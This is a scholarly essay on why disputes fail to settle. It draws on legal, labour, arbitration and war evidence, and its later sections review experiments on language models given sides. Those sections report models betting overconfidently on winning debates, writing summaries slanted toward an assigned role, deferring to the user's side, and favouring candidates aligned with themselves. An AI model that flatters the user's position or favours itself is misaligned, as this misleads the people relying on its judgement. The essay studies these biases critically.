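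*A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement* (Prescott and Spier, 2016) treats such contracts as points on a continuum between a full trial and a full settlement. On this view, parties who can't agree on a price may still reach a smaller agreement. As a review on the legal site Jotwell summarises it, an agreement can be worthwhile because it cuts costs, reduces risk or raises what the parties expect to receive, even if the litigation continues.

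However, high-low agreements can also cause trials. The two parties in the table would have settled for between 53,000 and 57,000 dollars, but with a high-low agreement they go to court and spend another 4,000 dollars. In *Contracting on Litigation*, Spier and Prescott (2018) find that contracts that depend on the outcome lower the settlement rate and increase the amount and cost of litigation, and that the effect is stronger when the parties can make such contracts with outsiders, such as litigation funders and insurers.

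There is a partial offset when each side spends more because the other does. A high-low agreement leaves them less to fight over, and Prescott and colleagues show that it can therefore prevent some wasteful spending.

### Immediate agreement with unrestricted contracts

If parties can bet on anything they disagree about, it is not clear why optimism would delay a deal. *Bargaining over Risky Assets* (Yildiz 2002) shows that in one class of models, optimism need not cause delay.

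In his model, two risk-averse people own assets that will pay out on a fixed future date. Public news about the payments arrives gradually, and each person has their own view of what that news will be. Waiting leaves them less risk to share, since nobody can insure against news that has already arrived, but it doesn't shrink the assets. The two take turns making offers, and each offer expires at once if the other person refuses it.

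Yildiz assumes that the parties can sign any Pareto-optimal contract, so they must be able to share risk and to bet on the events they disagree about. He proves that there is then always an equilibrium in which they agree immediately, and that every other equilibrium gives them the same payoffs. If trade offers some gain and each party always has some chance of making the next offer, immediate agreement is usually the only outcome.

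He also gives an example of delay when bets are impossible. Ann and Bob each own an asset. One asset will pay 16 dollars, and the other will pay either 9 dollars or nothing, with equal chances. Tomorrow they will learn which is which, and Bob will then make an offer. Each is certain that their own asset is the safe one. Each values a sum of money at its square root, so a certain 16 dollars is worth 4, and an even chance of 9 dollars is worth 1.5.

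Suppose they can trade only shares in the assets and fixed amounts of cash. Ann expects 4 if she waits. Bob expects about 4.24 if he waits, because he thinks Ann will discover that she holds the risky asset and will sell most of it cheaply to reduce her risk. No trade available today gives each of them as much as they expect from waiting, so they wait. If they can bet, they can agree that whoever turns out to own the safe asset gets both assets. Each is certain of winning and values the bet at 4.5, so they sign today.

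Yildiz concludes that earlier models in which optimism causes delay, including his own, implicitly assumed that the parties could not make side bets. He also shows that delay does not require different beliefs, with an example in which two people with the same beliefs wait because they can exchange assets but not cash.

Offers to bet need to expire before the outcome is known. If Ann's offer stayed open until after the news, Bob would wait and accept only if he had won. Ann would foresee this and offer nothing worth having. The same would happen to a plaintiff who left an offer to bet on the verdict open until the jury returned.

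### When a bet cannot replace a settlement

The parties need to base the contract on an outcome that a third party can verify. A court can easily check a verdict or a share price, but a union that disagrees with a firm about next year's profits would have to trust the firm's accounts. In the models with a shrinking dollar, Ann and Bob disagree about who will have the stronger bargaining position next week, which would be hard to write into a contract outside a model.

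The loser must also have enough money to pay. If the customer has only 50,000 dollars, a promise to pay 100,000 after losing is worth at most half its face value. This problem is common in the Mexico City court, where more than half of the workers who win a judgment cannot collect anything.

Betting can also distort what the parties do. Risk-neutral optimists would want to bet far more than the original claim, which might break gambling laws. Prescott and colleagues exclude such bets from their model, along with the bets on one's own defeat that Gould noticed, which would give a party a reason to sabotage its own case. Most jurisdictions restrict even ordinary high-low agreements, according to the Civil Jury Project's *High Low Agreements*.

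Private information makes bets harder to agree on, because a party's willingness to bet may be a sign that it has evidence the other lacks. If the customer has seen a document that ruins the supplier's case, its willingness to bet on the verdict is bad news for the supplier, who should refuse or ask for better odds. Bets work best when the parties disagree because of different priors or bias, and each knows that the other has no secret evidence.

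War is the hardest case. East and West could write a treaty whose terms depended on who would win, but only a war would show that, and fighting it would destroy much of what they wanted to divide. No court could then make the loser honor the treaty. To avoid the war, they would need to bet on a less destructive event that both accepted as a measure of strength and neither could rig.

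## Evidence from courts, wage talks, arbitration and wars

Records of real disputes seldom show what either side expected, so researchers have to infer beliefs from what the parties did or use an observable proxy. But private information can often explain the same behaviour.

### Malpractice claims in Florida

Florida keeps records of medical malpractice claims, including when the patient filed suit, how the case ended and what the defendant paid. Watanabe fitted his 2006 model to claims from 1985 to 1999. According to Yildiz, the patient and the doctor in this model start with different estimates of the patient's chance of winning. Evidence arrives at random times, and both sides count each piece the same way, as in *Waiting to Persuade*.

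Watanabe looked for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the recorded delays and payments. On average, plaintiffs start out believing they have a 0.957 chance of winning, while defendants put the plaintiff's chance at 0.298. The estimated true rate is 0.498. With these values, the model produces an average delay of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, compared with an actual average of 7.4.

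The estimates imply a belief gap of 0.66. By the simple inequality, the average pair could not settle on the first day unless a trial cost at least two thirds of the stake. They can settle later because new evidence dilutes their starting beliefs. Under the counting rule, the gap falls to 0.2 once the new evidence has a little over twice the weight of their starting beliefs.

The figures are only as reliable as the model, because nobody asked these patients and doctors what they expected. The model assumes that neither side has secret evidence, so any delay caused by private information will look like optimism. Sieg (2000), in *Estimating a Bargaining Model with Asymmetric Information*, applied the rival theory, based on private information, to malpractice records from the same Florida source. In that model, one side makes a single demand and the other accepts it or goes to court. The fact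 that both kinds of model can be fitted to such records is little evidence of which is right.

Merlo and Tang (2019) also studied Florida claims. In an early version of the paper from 2016, they model the settlement conference that Florida law requires before a trial, where the doctor makes one offer. Both sides know what a jury would award if the patient won, and they disagree only about the patient's chance of winning. The doctor offers what a trial is worth to the patient, unless the doctor expects a trial to cost less. An accepted offer, as a share of the likely award, therefore shows how confident the patient was of winning.

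| Severity of injury | Patient's chance, according to the patient | Patient's chance, according to the doctor | Belief gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Medium | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| High | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Death | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

These gaps are much smaller than Watanabe's 0.66, although both estimates use the same state department's records. Part of the difference may be real, because Watanabe estimates beliefs at the start of a dispute and the conference comes later, when the parties have seen more evidence. But the assumptions also affect the estimates. The early version uses a formula for beliefs that rules out a negative gap, so it assumes some optimism in every case. It also gives the doctor all the bargaining power. If patients can bargain for more than their minimum, the estimate of their confidence will include the effect of their bargaining skill.

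The estimates also fit poorly with court outcomes. The early version analyses 1,161 court decisions and 251 court awards, which would put the patients' win rate at about 22 per cent. Yet the table implies that in fatal cases both sides expected the patient's family to win almost nine times in ten. The cases that reach court may be the weak ones, but the model cannot account for that because it assumes that verdicts are unrelated to the beliefs that determine which cases get there.

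The published paper concludes that as injuries become more severe, patients become more optimistic and doctors more pessimistic, while their joint optimism shrinks. This might explain why serious cases settled more often. In the early version, 71 per cent of low-severity claims against board-certified doctors settled, compared with 83 per cent of claims involving a death. Posner's inequality with fixed costs would predict the opposite, since serious claims are larger. Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019), which announced the paper and its 6,405 cases, presents it as showing that unrealistic expectations make settlement less likely. The model cannot test that claim, since it assumes that a case goes to trial when optimism is too large relative to the cost.

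Researchers measured the belief gap more directly in Mexico City's labour court by asking workers and firms for their own estimates. The gap averaged 0.47. The court and the kind of claim differ from those in Florida, but this result makes a substantial gap there more plausible than the early Merlo and Tang estimates do.

### Win rates when trials are rare

Priest and Klein's model predicts that, as trials become rarer, plaintiffs will win about half of them. In *Estimating the Costs and Benefits of the Judiciary*, De Mot, Fabbri and Rickman (2018) show that if one side has private information, plaintiffs' share of victories should instead fall towards zero when the defendant is the informed side and approach one when the plaintiff is. They also review the attempts to test these predictions.

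Priest and Klein found that plaintiffs won 48 per cent of jury trials in Cook County, Illinois, from 1959 to 1979. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for malpractice to 66 per cent for injuries to workers. An average close to half is weak support for the theory, which predicts a trend.

Joel Waldfogel tested the trend in 1995. He compared types of case within one federal court district, some of which went to trial more often than others, and estimated what the win rate would be if the trial rate fell to zero. His estimate was 48 per cent, or 54 per cent when he compared judges instead, using only tort cases. Both are close to half. The method assumes that if groups with high trial rates went to trial less often, their win rates would resemble those of groups with low trial rates.

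Waldfogel also used Priest and Klein's model to estimate how much each side had at stake and how large the parties' errors were in judging their cases. Peter Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) then compared the estimates with other evidence, such as how many plaintiffs and defendants went to court repeatedly and how many plaintiffs had no lawyer. The estimates matched this evidence for tort, contract and intellectual property cases. The match was much worse for labour, civil rights and prisoner cases until Siegelman and Waldfogel changed the model to allow plaintiffs to judge their cases less accurately than defendants did.

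That change moves the model closer to private information, since a party may judge less accurately because it knows less. Evan Osborne reported in 1999 that defendants predicted the outcomes of unsettled cases significantly better than plaintiffs did. He took this to mean that defendants are more often the informed side. It could also mean that defendants, who are often insurers or large firms, have more experience.

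Waldfogel compared the two theories in 1998 and found little sign of one-sided selection among cases that reached trial. He thought private information was more likely to matter early in a suit, before the parties have exchanged evidence. If so, both theories could be partly right, with private information delaying some settlements and differences of opinion taking a few cases to a verdict. But Gelbach showed that win rates cannot tell us which theory is right without further assumptions.

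### Settlement offers that the parties refused

*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) covers 2,054 California cases from 2002 to 2005 in which talks failed and a judge, jury or arbitrator decided the outcome. It compares each outcome with the last offers the parties had turned down, and counts a refusal as an error if the party did no better than it would have by accepting.

| Outcome | Share of cases | Average loss from refusing |
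|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff did no better than the defendant's last offer | 61% | $43,100 |
| Defendant did no better than the plaintiff's last demand | 24% | $1,140,000 |
| The result fell between the two | 15% | none |

Samuel Gross, Kent Syverud and Jeffrey Rachlinski had found similar error rates in earlier studies of Californian cases. Plaintiffs were wrong much more often, but defendants' mistakes cost much more.

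The 61 per cent is not a reliable measure of overconfidence, because a sensible refusal can turn out badly. Suppose the supplier in the 100,000-dollar lawsuit knows it has a 0.5 chance of winning. A trial is worth 40,000 dollars to it, so it should refuse an offer of 30,000. Half the time it will lose, and the refusal will look like an error.

The error rates alone do not show that either side overrated its chances. Weighted by the number of cases, the study's last offers averaged about 112,000 dollars, the last demands 667,000, and the awards 536,000. So before legal costs, plaintiffs as a group gained by refusing the offers, and defendants as a group gained by refusing the demands. However, a few enormous awards have a large effect on these averages, and the typical plaintiff would still have done better to accept.

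The figures also don't measure what either side would have accepted, because a party's final demand can exceed its reservation value. Rachlinski preferred an explanation that involves no difference in forecasts. A plaintiff chooses between a sure gain and a gamble, whereas a defendant chooses between a sure loss and a gamble. People tend to avoid risk when they expect to gain and accept it when they expect to lose, so defendants would refuse reasonable demands and gamble on a trial instead.

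Private information could account for some refusals too. A defendant who knows that its paperwork is bad might offer little in the hope that the plaintiff will not find out. Kiser and colleagues provide some indirect evidence against this as the main cause. California expanded the parties' right to see each other's evidence, partly to end what lawyers called trial by ambush, and expanded it further with a law of 1986. Yet in samples from 1964 to 2004, the share of cases in which neither side had made an error fell from 27 to 14 per cent, and the errors grew more expensive even after allowing for inflation. However, disclosure may have led the parties to settle the cases in which it revealed a secret, leaving only the cases it could not help in the sample.

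Kiser and colleagues point out that settled cases have no verdict to compare with the settlement, so their results apply only to disputes that went to a decision. The same limitation affects their findings on formal offers under section 998 of California's civil procedure code. A party that refuses such an offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs. When only the defendant had made a formal offer, plaintiffs did no better than the last offer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent when nobody had made one. Kiser and colleagues suggest that the penalty may encourage gambling. That would fit the theory of fee rules, in which shifting costs raises the amount at stake in the verdict, but defendants may also be more likely to make formal offers when they have strong cases.

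### How well lawyers forecast their own cases

Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with a case set for trial to name the minimum result they would consider a success and to estimate their chance of achieving it. When the cases ended, the lawyers proved to have been overconfident overall. Lawyers with more years of practice did no better at matching their estimates to their actual success rates.

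In an early unpublished version, which Kiser and colleagues cite, about 56 per cent of the lawyers achieved their goal. Those working for a share of the winnings were as confident as the others but succeeded only 42 per cent of the time. Lawyers who gave themselves a low chance tended to succeed more often than they expected, and those who gave themselves a high chance tended to succeed less often than they expected.

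The researchers also asked some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fall short of their goal, and this did not improve their forecasts. In the accident case, by contrast, students who listed the weaknesses of their own side became much less biased. The two exercises differed somewhat, and a lawyer who has worked on a case for months has a more settled view than a student who has just read the file. Even so, the lawyers' result makes it doubtful that listing weaknesses would work as well in real litigation.

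Private information doesn't easily explain this overconfidence. A lawyer who knows something the other side doesn't should forecast better, and lawyers who know less should allow for that. Selection is a more serious alternative explanation, because Priest and Klein's model predicts overconfidence among lawyers who reach trial even if lawyers in general are unbiased. The forecasts also don't measure the gap between the two sides' beliefs, because each lawyer chose a goal and both sides could achieve theirs if the result fell in the middle.

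Even accurate forecasts might not produce a settlement that suits the client. Watanabe (2007), in *Estimating the Degree of Expert's Agency Problem*, studied malpractice lawyers who pay the legal costs themselves and take a share of what the patient recovers. Such a lawyer wants to stop pursuing a case sooner than the client does, because he or she pays the full cost of continuing but receives only part of the gain. In Mexico City, though, lawyers seemed more willing than their clients to wait for a judgment. Settlement data therefore reflect lawyers' incentives as well as beliefs, and the direction in which those incentives affect settlement can vary from one court to another.

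Reputation can also cause a trial when both sides agree about the odds. De Mot and colleagues describe a claim for 10,000 that both sides know the plaintiff has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A trial costs each side 2,000, so settling would save them 4,000 in total. But if going to court would frighten later claimants into accepting less, and the defendant values this at 5,000, no settlement can satisfy both. An insurer may be in this position in many of the cases it fights, and a researcher who sees only that the talks failed could mistake the insurer's strategy for optimism.

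### Teachers' pay in Pennsylvania

In wage talks, where there is no verdict to predict, both sides often argue from what other employers pay. Babcock, Xianghong Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, surveyed the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards across Pennsylvania about which other districts they considered comparable to their own for pay negotiations.

Both sides listed about the same number of districts, but not the same ones. Teachers earned an average of 27,633 dollars in the districts that the unions listed and 26,922 dollars in those that the boards listed. This 711-dollar difference was about 2.4 per cent of a teacher's salary, at a time when annual raises averaged less than 5 per cent. The researchers estimated that a strike was about 49 per cent more likely when average pay was 1,000 dollars higher in the union's listed districts than in the board's,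 compared with when it was the same in both.

This study has advantages over the accident case. The respondents were experienced negotiators whose disputes involved real money, and they had little to gain by exaggerating in a survey. Private information also does not easily explain why the lists differ, because salaries in neighbouring districts were public.

The lists measure what respondents think is fair, not how they expect a strike to end. A union could think that its teachers deserve as much as those in a richer district while knowing that a strike would not win it. So the study supports the part of the argument about fairness, but is weaker evidence about disagreement over the fallback. It also cannot prove that different comparisons cause strikes. A bitter history could lead to both, and a president who has spent years quoting certain districts in negotiations may have repeated them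 in the survey.

Private information may still explain part of what happens in wage talks. If firms endure strikes to show that they cannot afford more, longer strikes should end in lower wages. In 1989 Sheena McConnell found a small decline of this kind in American contracts, but in 1990 David Card found no clear relationship in Canadian ones. If optimism causes strikes, longer strikes need not end in lower wages, because the wage would depend on which side had been more mistaken.

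### The objection from arbitration

Many public employees in the United States cannot legally strike, and if talks fail, an arbitrator sets their pay. In conventional arbitration the arbitrator can choose any figure, and fewer disputes settle under it than under final-offer arbitration. Henry Farber and Max Bazerman argued in 1989 that optimism cannot explain this difference.

For example, a union and a city might disagree about what raise an arbitrator will consider right. The union expects 5.5 per cent on average and the city expects 4.5. Each believes the arbitrator's view is normally distributed around its own average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Both are risk neutral and know each other's expectations. Under conventional arbitration, if the arbitrator ignores their demands, the raises they expect are one point apart.

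Under final-offer arbitration, each side has to balance a more favourable proposal against a smaller chance that the arbitrator picks it. The union does best by proposing a raise of about 7.0 per cent, and the city by proposing about 3.0. The union thinks it has a 69 per cent chance of winning, so it expects an average raise of 5.75. The city is equally confident and expects 4.25, so their expectations are now 1.5 points apart.

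If arbitration cost the two sides a combined 1.2 points of pay, they could settle under conventional arbitration but not under final-offer arbitration. The final-offer rule gives each side a reason to moderate its proposal, but optimists moderate less because they think the arbitrator already favors their position. In this simple case, then, optimism should lead to fewer settlements under final-offer arbitration, but in practice that rule produces more.

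Risk aversion could reverse the prediction if the final-offer rule made arbitration a much bigger gamble. Farber and Bazerman checked this by using published estimates of how arbitrators decide to calculate the contract zone for two risk-averse parties with the same expectations. The zone was wider under conventional arbitration, so a given difference in expectations should prevent fewer deals under that rule. But observed settlement rates are higher under final-offer arbitration.

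This result arguably counts against optimism only as the sole cause of impasse. Conventional arbitrators often compromise between the two sides' positions, so a party that concedes during the talks may get a worse award if the talks fail. This gives each side a reason not to concede, whatever award it expects. Under the final-offer rule, an extreme position is more likely to lose. If this effect is large enough, more disputes could settle before a ruling under final-offer arbitration, even though optimism is a greater obstacle to agreement there. The places that chose one system may also differ from those that chose the other in ways that affect settlement.

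Farber and Bazerman's objection does not depend on negotiators having realistic expectations. Margaret Neale and Bazerman found overconfidence even in experienced negotiators, in a 1985 study that Yildiz cites. But the comparison suggests that something other than overconfidence accounts for most of the difference in settlement rates.

Baseball provides a cleaner test of whether optimism or private information explains bargaining failure. When a major-league player and his club cannot agree on a salary, they can go to final-offer arbitration. Statistics on players' performance are public, so Amy Farmer, Paul Pecorino and Victor Stango (2004) could estimate what a typical player with a given record would ask for and what his club would offer. They then looked at players who asked for more than the estimate for their record.

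If such a player knows something good about himself that the statistics miss, he should get a higher salary than others with the same record. If he is simply too optimistic, the arbitrator will choose the club's figure more often and he should get less. De Mot and colleagues report that, among pairs that went to arbitration, more aggressive demands led to lower salaries, as one would expect if the players were too optimistic. The test depends on the assumption that arbitrators would recognise and reward good private information, and it provides little evidence about the many players who settle beforehand.

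Hiring an expert might reduce this kind of mistake. Orley Ashenfelter and Gordon Dahl studied final-offer arbitration of police and firefighter pay disputes in New Jersey, where either side could hire an agent to help prepare its case. A side did better when only it had an agent. The advantage disappeared when both had one, so each side had a reason to hire an agent even though together they would have saved money by hiring none.

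An agent may help by correcting a client's inflated idea of what the arbitrator will accept, and better proposals would then be evidence that the bias had hurt the client. But an agent can also help by presenting the case more persuasively, even if the client has no bias. Expert agents can be overconfident too, as the lawyers' forecasts show.

### Secret allies and war games

Evidence about wars is thinner, largely because nobody asks leaders to estimate their chances of winning before they fight. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub (2016) therefore studied secret alliances, a source of disagreement that historians can identify afterwards.

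Suppose East and West both think West has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each side 0.1 of what they are fighting over. Then a third state secretly promises to help West, which raises West's estimate to 0.75 while East's stays at 0.5. The gap of 0.25 is larger than the combined cost of war, 0.2, so no settlement is acceptable to both. Bas and Schub found that secret commitments of this kind were associated with a higher risk of conflict.

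Their study tests Fearon's version of the idea, in which private information causes mutual optimism. It provides no evidence that leaders with the same information disagree, because a secret alliance is information that only one side has. They also had to assume that the opponent didn't know about the treaty and that the ally's promise made the signatory more confident. A state that expects a war has more reason to look for secret allies, so approaching conflict may have caused some of the alliances.

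Researchers can measure confidence directly in war games. Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006) asked 200 people how well they expected to do compared with the other players, then had them play national leaders in a simulated crisis. On average, they expected to do better than most of the others, which cannot be true of everyone. Those with higher expectations were more likely to attack without provocation. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

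The players had no secret reports about their opponents' armies, so private information in Fearon's sense probably does not explain their confidence. But the game did not assign confidence at random, and an aggressive person might both expect to win and enjoy attacking. The same problem arises with combative students in the accident case. The players also risked very little, and no cabinet or general staff could question their decisions.

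Officials who advise on real wars are overconfident too. In a study published in 2025, Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. He found that they were overwhelmingly overconfident, although a few minutes of training helped. This is evidence that experience in government does not produce good calibration, but it does not establish mutual optimism. Someone who is too sure of the answers to factual questions may be as likely to overrate an enemy as to underrate it, and officials on opposing sides who are both certain that the same side will win do not disagree about the outcome.

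### Why beliefs before a war are hard to measure

Leaders have reasons to misstate their expectations. A government that wants to deter an attack or rally its own people will sound confident whatever it expects, and one that wants foreign help may exaggerate the danger. Private papers are more reliable, but a researcher needs them from both sides, and archives may stay closed for decades. Memoirs are less reliable than private papers because their authors know how the war ended.

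Leaders also rarely mean the same thing by winning. One may expect to hold the capital and the other to survive a long siege, and both can be right. Historical documents seldom give both sides' estimates for the same event, so researchers often use counts of soldiers, steel production or military spending instead. These measure each state's strength, but two governments can read the same figures differently, and the theory of mutual optimism is about that difference.

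Historians write much more about wars than about crises that ended peacefully. If they look for overconfidence only in the wars, they cannot tell whether it was less common when leaders settled.

Battles at sea avoid some of these problems. David Lindsey (2019) used naval battles in the age of sail to study mutual optimism. Navies recorded how many guns each ship carried, and a captain with enough room and a favourable wind could often decline to fight. Fey and Ramsay's theorem depends on both sides having to choose to fight, and these battles come closer to that condition than most wars do. But captains usually had orders and only a few hours to decide, and they could not offer the enemy territory to avoid a battle.

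## What language models believe when they are given a side

Researchers who study real disputes can rarely ask both sides what they expect, and they can never make a plaintiff start again as the defendant. With a language model, they can easily do both by running two copies, assigning them opposite sides, asking each to estimate its chances, and then repeating the experiment with the sides swapped. The copies are identical, so they share a prior more exactly than any two people could. If their forecasts differ, the cause must be the side each was assigned, what each has read or written since, or randomness in how the model chooses words.

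### Sixty debates

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. A balanced schedule assigned the sides, so no model could pick the case it found stronger. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round. After each speech, the debater placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in a note hidden from its opponent. Both sides wrote their opening speeches at the same time, so they placed their first bets before reading each other's case.

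One side wins each debate, so well-calibrated debaters would bet 50 on average. The actual average was 72.9 after the opening speeches, 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closing speeches, and the debaters became more confident as they read more of the case against them.

In 37 of the 60 debates, or 61.7 per cent, both sides finished more than 75 per cent confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible, which is slightly too strong. Each debater bets before seeing the opponent's latest speech, and two parties with different information can both be optimistic, as the two states in Aumann's example were. But if the debaters are calibrated, more than three claims above 75 per cent must come true for each one that fails. When both sides make such a claim, one comes true and one fails, so there must be more than two other debates in which only the winner was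 that confident. Calibrated debaters would therefore both be above 75 per cent in fewer than a third of their debates.

Some of this confidence might have come from a model thinking that it argues better than other models. To rule this out, Prasad and Nguyen had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that the opponent was equally capable. The average bet after the opening speeches fell to 64.1, and it rose to 75.2 by the end. Meer and Van Wesep's 2007 study of college debaters, which Prasad and Nguyen use as a comparison, found an average of 65 per cent, so the models began these debates about as optimistic as the college debaters.

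In another version, the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent. The average bet started at 50.0 but still rose to 57.1. Some models may simply have repeated the 50 in the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini bet exactly 50 in all twelve of its opening rounds, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36.

When the debaters were asked to criticise their own position, their bets rose three points, from 67.0 to 70.1, compared with ten or eleven points in the debates without that request or any mention of 50 per cent. Self-criticism seems to have limited the growth in their confidence without removing their initial optimism. Listing weaknesses worked better for the MBA students in the accident case.

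Models sometimes give up a position when they are free to. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models discuss their answers to questions about cause and effect. A model that defended its answer did not become less confident after criticism. But in 577 cases, the discussion corrected a first speaker that had been wrong and more than 90 per cent confident. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters could not change sides, so they could only answer a good argument from the opponent.

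### How costly a dispute would have to be

If two parties estimate their own chances of winning at p₁ and p₂, the belief gap is p₁ + p₂ − 1. No fixed settlement satisfies both parties when this gap is larger than the cost of a trial as a share of the stake. The table applies this to the average bets, treating each bet as a probability of winning and the debate's result as the verdict.

| Debate | Average bet, opening | Average bet, closing | Belief gap, opening | Belief gap, closing |
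|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Copies, each seeing the other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| With a request for self-criticism | 67.0 | 70.1 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Copies, with the chance stated as 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

After their opening speeches, two average debaters from different models would settle the 100,000-dollar lawsuit only if their combined trial costs were more than 46,000 dollars. By the end of the debate, those costs would have to be more than 67,000 dollars. The trial costs 20,000 dollars, so only the copies that knew their chance of winning was even would have a contract zone. The opening gap of 0.46 is close to the 0.47 that Sadka and colleagues measured between workers and firms in Mexico City's labour court.

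In the accident case, the saving from a settlement shrank with each round. If the parties also grow more confident each round, as the debaters did here, the contract zone shrinks for both reasons, so two such agents would probably settle early or not at all.

The models also differed widely. In debates between copies of the same model, the opening bets of a small DeepSeek model averaged 76.7, a gap of 0.53. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 56.3, a gap of 0.13, so two copies of it could have settled the lawsuit. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 43.3, so two copies of it would have been pessimistic, and the contract zone would have been wider than the cost of the trial. Each of these averages comes from only twelve bets, and Gemini's bets varied a great deal. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger models, or those trained to reason at length before answering, were better calibrated in debate.

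All ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated the debates with the much stronger models of 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how optimistic a current model would be.

### Whether a bet is a belief

A high bet stops a settlement only if the model would act on it, and there are several reasons for doubt.

The betting rules made a high bet profitable for any debater that thought its chance of winning was better than even, so they did not reward accuracy. Suppose, to simplify, that a debater wins or loses the amount it bets. With a 0.55 chance of winning, it gains 5.50 dollars on average by betting 55 dollars, and 10 dollars by betting 100. Its best bet is therefore 100 dollars, whether its chance is 0.55 or 0.95. So a pair of bets above 50 is evidence that both sides expect to win, but the inequality depends on how strongly they expect it,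 and the bets are weak evidence of that. In the accident case, by contrast, participants earned a bonus for a forecast close to the judge's award.

However, the models did not fully follow this incentive, or their bets would have clustered at 0 and 100. They seem mostly to have treated the bet as the percentage the prompt asked for.

The models' notes explaining their bets did not always match the bets. For example, a model could write that the debate was close and then bet 75. In debates between different models, Prasad and Nguyen found a mismatch in about 9 per cent of the cases where the note contained a numerical estimate, and mismatches were more common in the other versions.

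Deliberate bluffing is less likely to explain the bets. Debaters had a reason to look confident when each side could see the other's bets, but their average opening bet was 63.5, compared with 64.1 when the bets were private. A difference that small could easily be chance.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured how often persuasion outside debate changed a model's stated position. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 72.7 per cent of cases when the persuader supplied relevant information, and in 65.7 per cent when the persuader encouraged it to take another perspective. These changes only partly matched changes in the models' later behaviour. An agent's stated chance of winning may therefore be a poor predictor of which offers it will refuse.

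In a simple, direct test, the experimenter could offer each debater a fixed share of a prize after the closing speeches, in place of the judges' decision, and raise the share until the debater accepted. A debater that bets 83 on winning but accepts 50 percent of the prize does not hold the belief that would cause an impasse.

### Summaries for one side

Babcock and Loewenstein attributed the bias in the accident case to selective reading. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, looked for something similar in language models. They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law, from several points of view. For each criminal case, the models wrote summaries as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence attorney and with no assigned role.

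Other models then listed the facts and legal reasoning in each decision, labelled each item as good or bad for the defendant, and checked whether the summary included it. The favourability score is the share of favourable items that the summary kept minus the share of unfavourable items it kept. Two evaluating models did the labelling and checking separately, so each score below has two values.

| Summary of a criminal case | Facts, in percentage points | Legal reasoning, in percentage points |
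|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 and 4.8 | −4.4 and −6.1 |
| Judge | 2.6 and 3.0 | −7.1 and −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 and 1.9 | −9.3 and −10.5 |
| Defence attorney | 1.2 and 4.1 | −2.5 and −3.6 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the summaries tend to favour the assigned role even when the model is instructed to be balanced, but only the judge and prosecutor prompts included such an instruction. The prosecutor prompt required attention to both incriminating and exculpatory facts, as Swiss law does. The defence attorney prompt instructed the model to give arguments supporting the client and rebut likely counterarguments, so a one-sided defence summary follows instructions.

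The evidence for bias despite a request for balance is therefore the difference between the prosecutor's summaries and the judge's. The prosecutor's were less favourable to the defendant in all four comparisons, by about 1 to 2.5 points. This is suggestive at most, because the scores varied by several points depending on which models did the extracting and checking. The summaries written with no role also kept more facts that helped the defendant than the defence attorney's did, which is hard to explain if the role biases which facts are kept.

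The effect on legal reasoning is larger. Summaries written for the defence were about 7 points more favourable to the defendant than those written for the prosecutor. They also included fewer facts overall than summaries written for judges, although o1 wrote 670 words on average for the defence and 380 for the judge.

The assigned role influenced readers more than the scores suggest. Three people with Swiss legal training rated summaries of ten cases. They judged every o1 summary written for the defence favourable to the defendant, but fewer than a fifth of those written for the prosecutor. Perhaps they responded to the rebuttals and the tone, which a count of included items doesn't measure. These proportions are rough because there were only five criminal cases and agreement among the raters was moderate.

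None of this measures a forecast, because each summarized decision already states who won, and a lawyer can write a one-sided brief while expecting to lose. The summaries matter to impasse if an agent later relies on its own. Cho and colleagues warn that small biases can grow when a summary feeds later steps. If an agent condensed a long file for the plaintiff and then estimated the plaintiff's chances from that summary, it would be relying on a version of the file that its opponent had never seen.

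### Taking the user's side

An agent that negotiates for somebody may also be biased because it knows which side it represents. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes right after a meal or let them soak. The user held one position in half of the prompts and the opposite position in the other half, so that the experiment could measure how much a model's support for a position depended on whether the user held it.

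The researchers then let the model consult a copy of itself that did not know which side the user was on. The two models they tested mostly deferred to the blind copy, and their decisions became similar to those of a model that was never told the user's side. The blind copy resembles the late group in the accident case, whose members read the file before they had a side. A model can consult such a copy even after it learns the user's side, whereas a person cannot forget which side they are on.

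If two agents running on the same model both got a blind opinion before negotiating, they would start from nearly the same estimate. But the experiment tested opinions about who was right, not predictions of what a court would decide, and it did not test whether a blind opinion would lead anyone to accept a deal.

Even a name can give a model a side. *Self-Blinding* varied the user's identity, while *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) varied the model's. In one study in the 2025 paper, the model evaluated a job candidate aligned either with it or with a rival model. It favored its own side more when the prompt gave its true name than when the prompt gave it the rival's name.

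### Impasse when the fallback is known

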